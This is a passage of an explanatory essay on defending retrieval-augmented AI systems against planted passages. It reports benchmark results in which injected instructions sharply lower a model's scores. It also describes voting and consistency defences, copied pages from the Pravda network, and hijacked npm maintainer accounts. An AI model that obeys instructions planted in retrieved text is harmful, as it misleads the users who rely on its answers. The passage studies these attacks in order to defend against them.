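The difference was greater when the model wrote short biographies. An instruction planted in the tenth passage lowered its score out of 100 from 81 to 10 without a defence, but only from 80 to 79 with ReliabilityRAG. With RobustRAG, the model scored only about 61, with or without the attack.

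The researchers prove that under certain conditions their method will very probably exclude every planted passage. One condition is that no more than two in ten passages are planted. If the second model never made a mistake, the method would work whenever fewer than half were planted. The model they used was about 91% accurate on ordinary tests of contradiction and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones, so a defence against three planted passages in ten relies partly on the model not making mistakes.

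ReliabilityRAG also needs more computation. For ten passages, it needs 11 answers from the main model instead of one, plus checks on 45 pairs. For larger searches, it draws small samples of passages, favouring higher-ranked ones. With 50 passages, 40% of them planted, this still performed reasonably well on one set of questions. All the models tested were small or are now old, so the scores may not apply to current chatbots.

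A planted passage also doesn't have to contradict the others. One that gives the right collection day and then praises the bakery would stay in the consistent set. In 2026, Wen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested defences against misleading promotion, and those defences also let some attacks through.

### Borrowed reputations and copied pages

Attackers try to take over accounts that have good reputations. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a software maintainer, describes strangers who contacted him on a professional-sounding pretext and asked him to install "review software". The same campaign targeted the maintainers of several other widely used packages. An attacker who controlled one of their accounts could publish under a name that developers have trusted for years. npm now makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address (Ose and Steindler,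 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*). This gives the real owner time to notice, but it doesn't help if the attacker leaves the address unchanged.

People can also exploit another source's reputation without hacking it, by posting on a respected site, buying an old web address that other sites still link to, or getting a respected source to cite them, as happened with the Pravda links in Wikipedia. Google's spam policy forbids some of this, but a retrieval system has to choose pages before anyone has investigated them. It can reduce the damage by limiting how much weight it gives to links and reputable addresses.

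Copied pages are a more basic problem for voting. The Pravda network can publish one Telegram post on dozens of sites, and a simple vote would count each copy separately. In the example with six planted passages, Thursday wins six to four. If all six came from one original and the system counted them as a single source, Tuesday would win four to one.

Exact copies are easy to find, but a language model can reword a page six times in a few seconds. Reworded copies may still be detectable if the pages have the same owner or were published within minutes of each other. Honest sources also copy one another. If fifty newspapers print the same news agency's report, they together provide only one piece of evidence about the event. Signatures would help to trace such copies if publishers kept them attached, but one person can also sign articles for fifty invented publications.

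### When the majority is wrong

Voting assumes that most sources are right, which often isn't true of news. Suppose the council really does move collections to Thursday. When it announces the change, nine older pages may still list Tuesday, and a majority vote would reject the only correct page. The council decides the day, so its notice should outweigh any number of other pages. Provenance is particularly useful here because it can show that the notice came from the council. But few questions have one source with that kind of authority, and a government isn't a reliable judge of its own conduct.

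Newcomers have no record to judge, so a system that trusts only established sources would ignore a new researcher's correct result or a small company's better product. It would also strengthen the bias towards familiar brands that Chu and Hou found. An agent loses little by refusing to follow an unknown author's instructions, but it should still consider the author's claims and evidence. On software projects, a person could review contributions from people with low reputations before accepting them, which is slower than automatic acceptance but still lets newcomers build a record.

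Smaller languages have fewer independent publishers, so a majority vote among sources in one of them may involve only two or three. A global ranking may also underrate a good local newspaper because few foreign sites link to it. Searching in other languages can help with international subjects, but foreign sites may have nothing on a local council, or may repeat the same rumour. Where the state controls most of the press, the majority may repeat the government's position.

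A minority view can be wrong, but a system that hides it makes the majority's errors harder to correct. On disputed questions, an AI reader could report the main positions and who holds them. It should not do this for every contradiction, or it would present invented stories as one side of a dispute. In a data void, it may be most useful for the system to report that it found only one page on the subject and to name the publisher.
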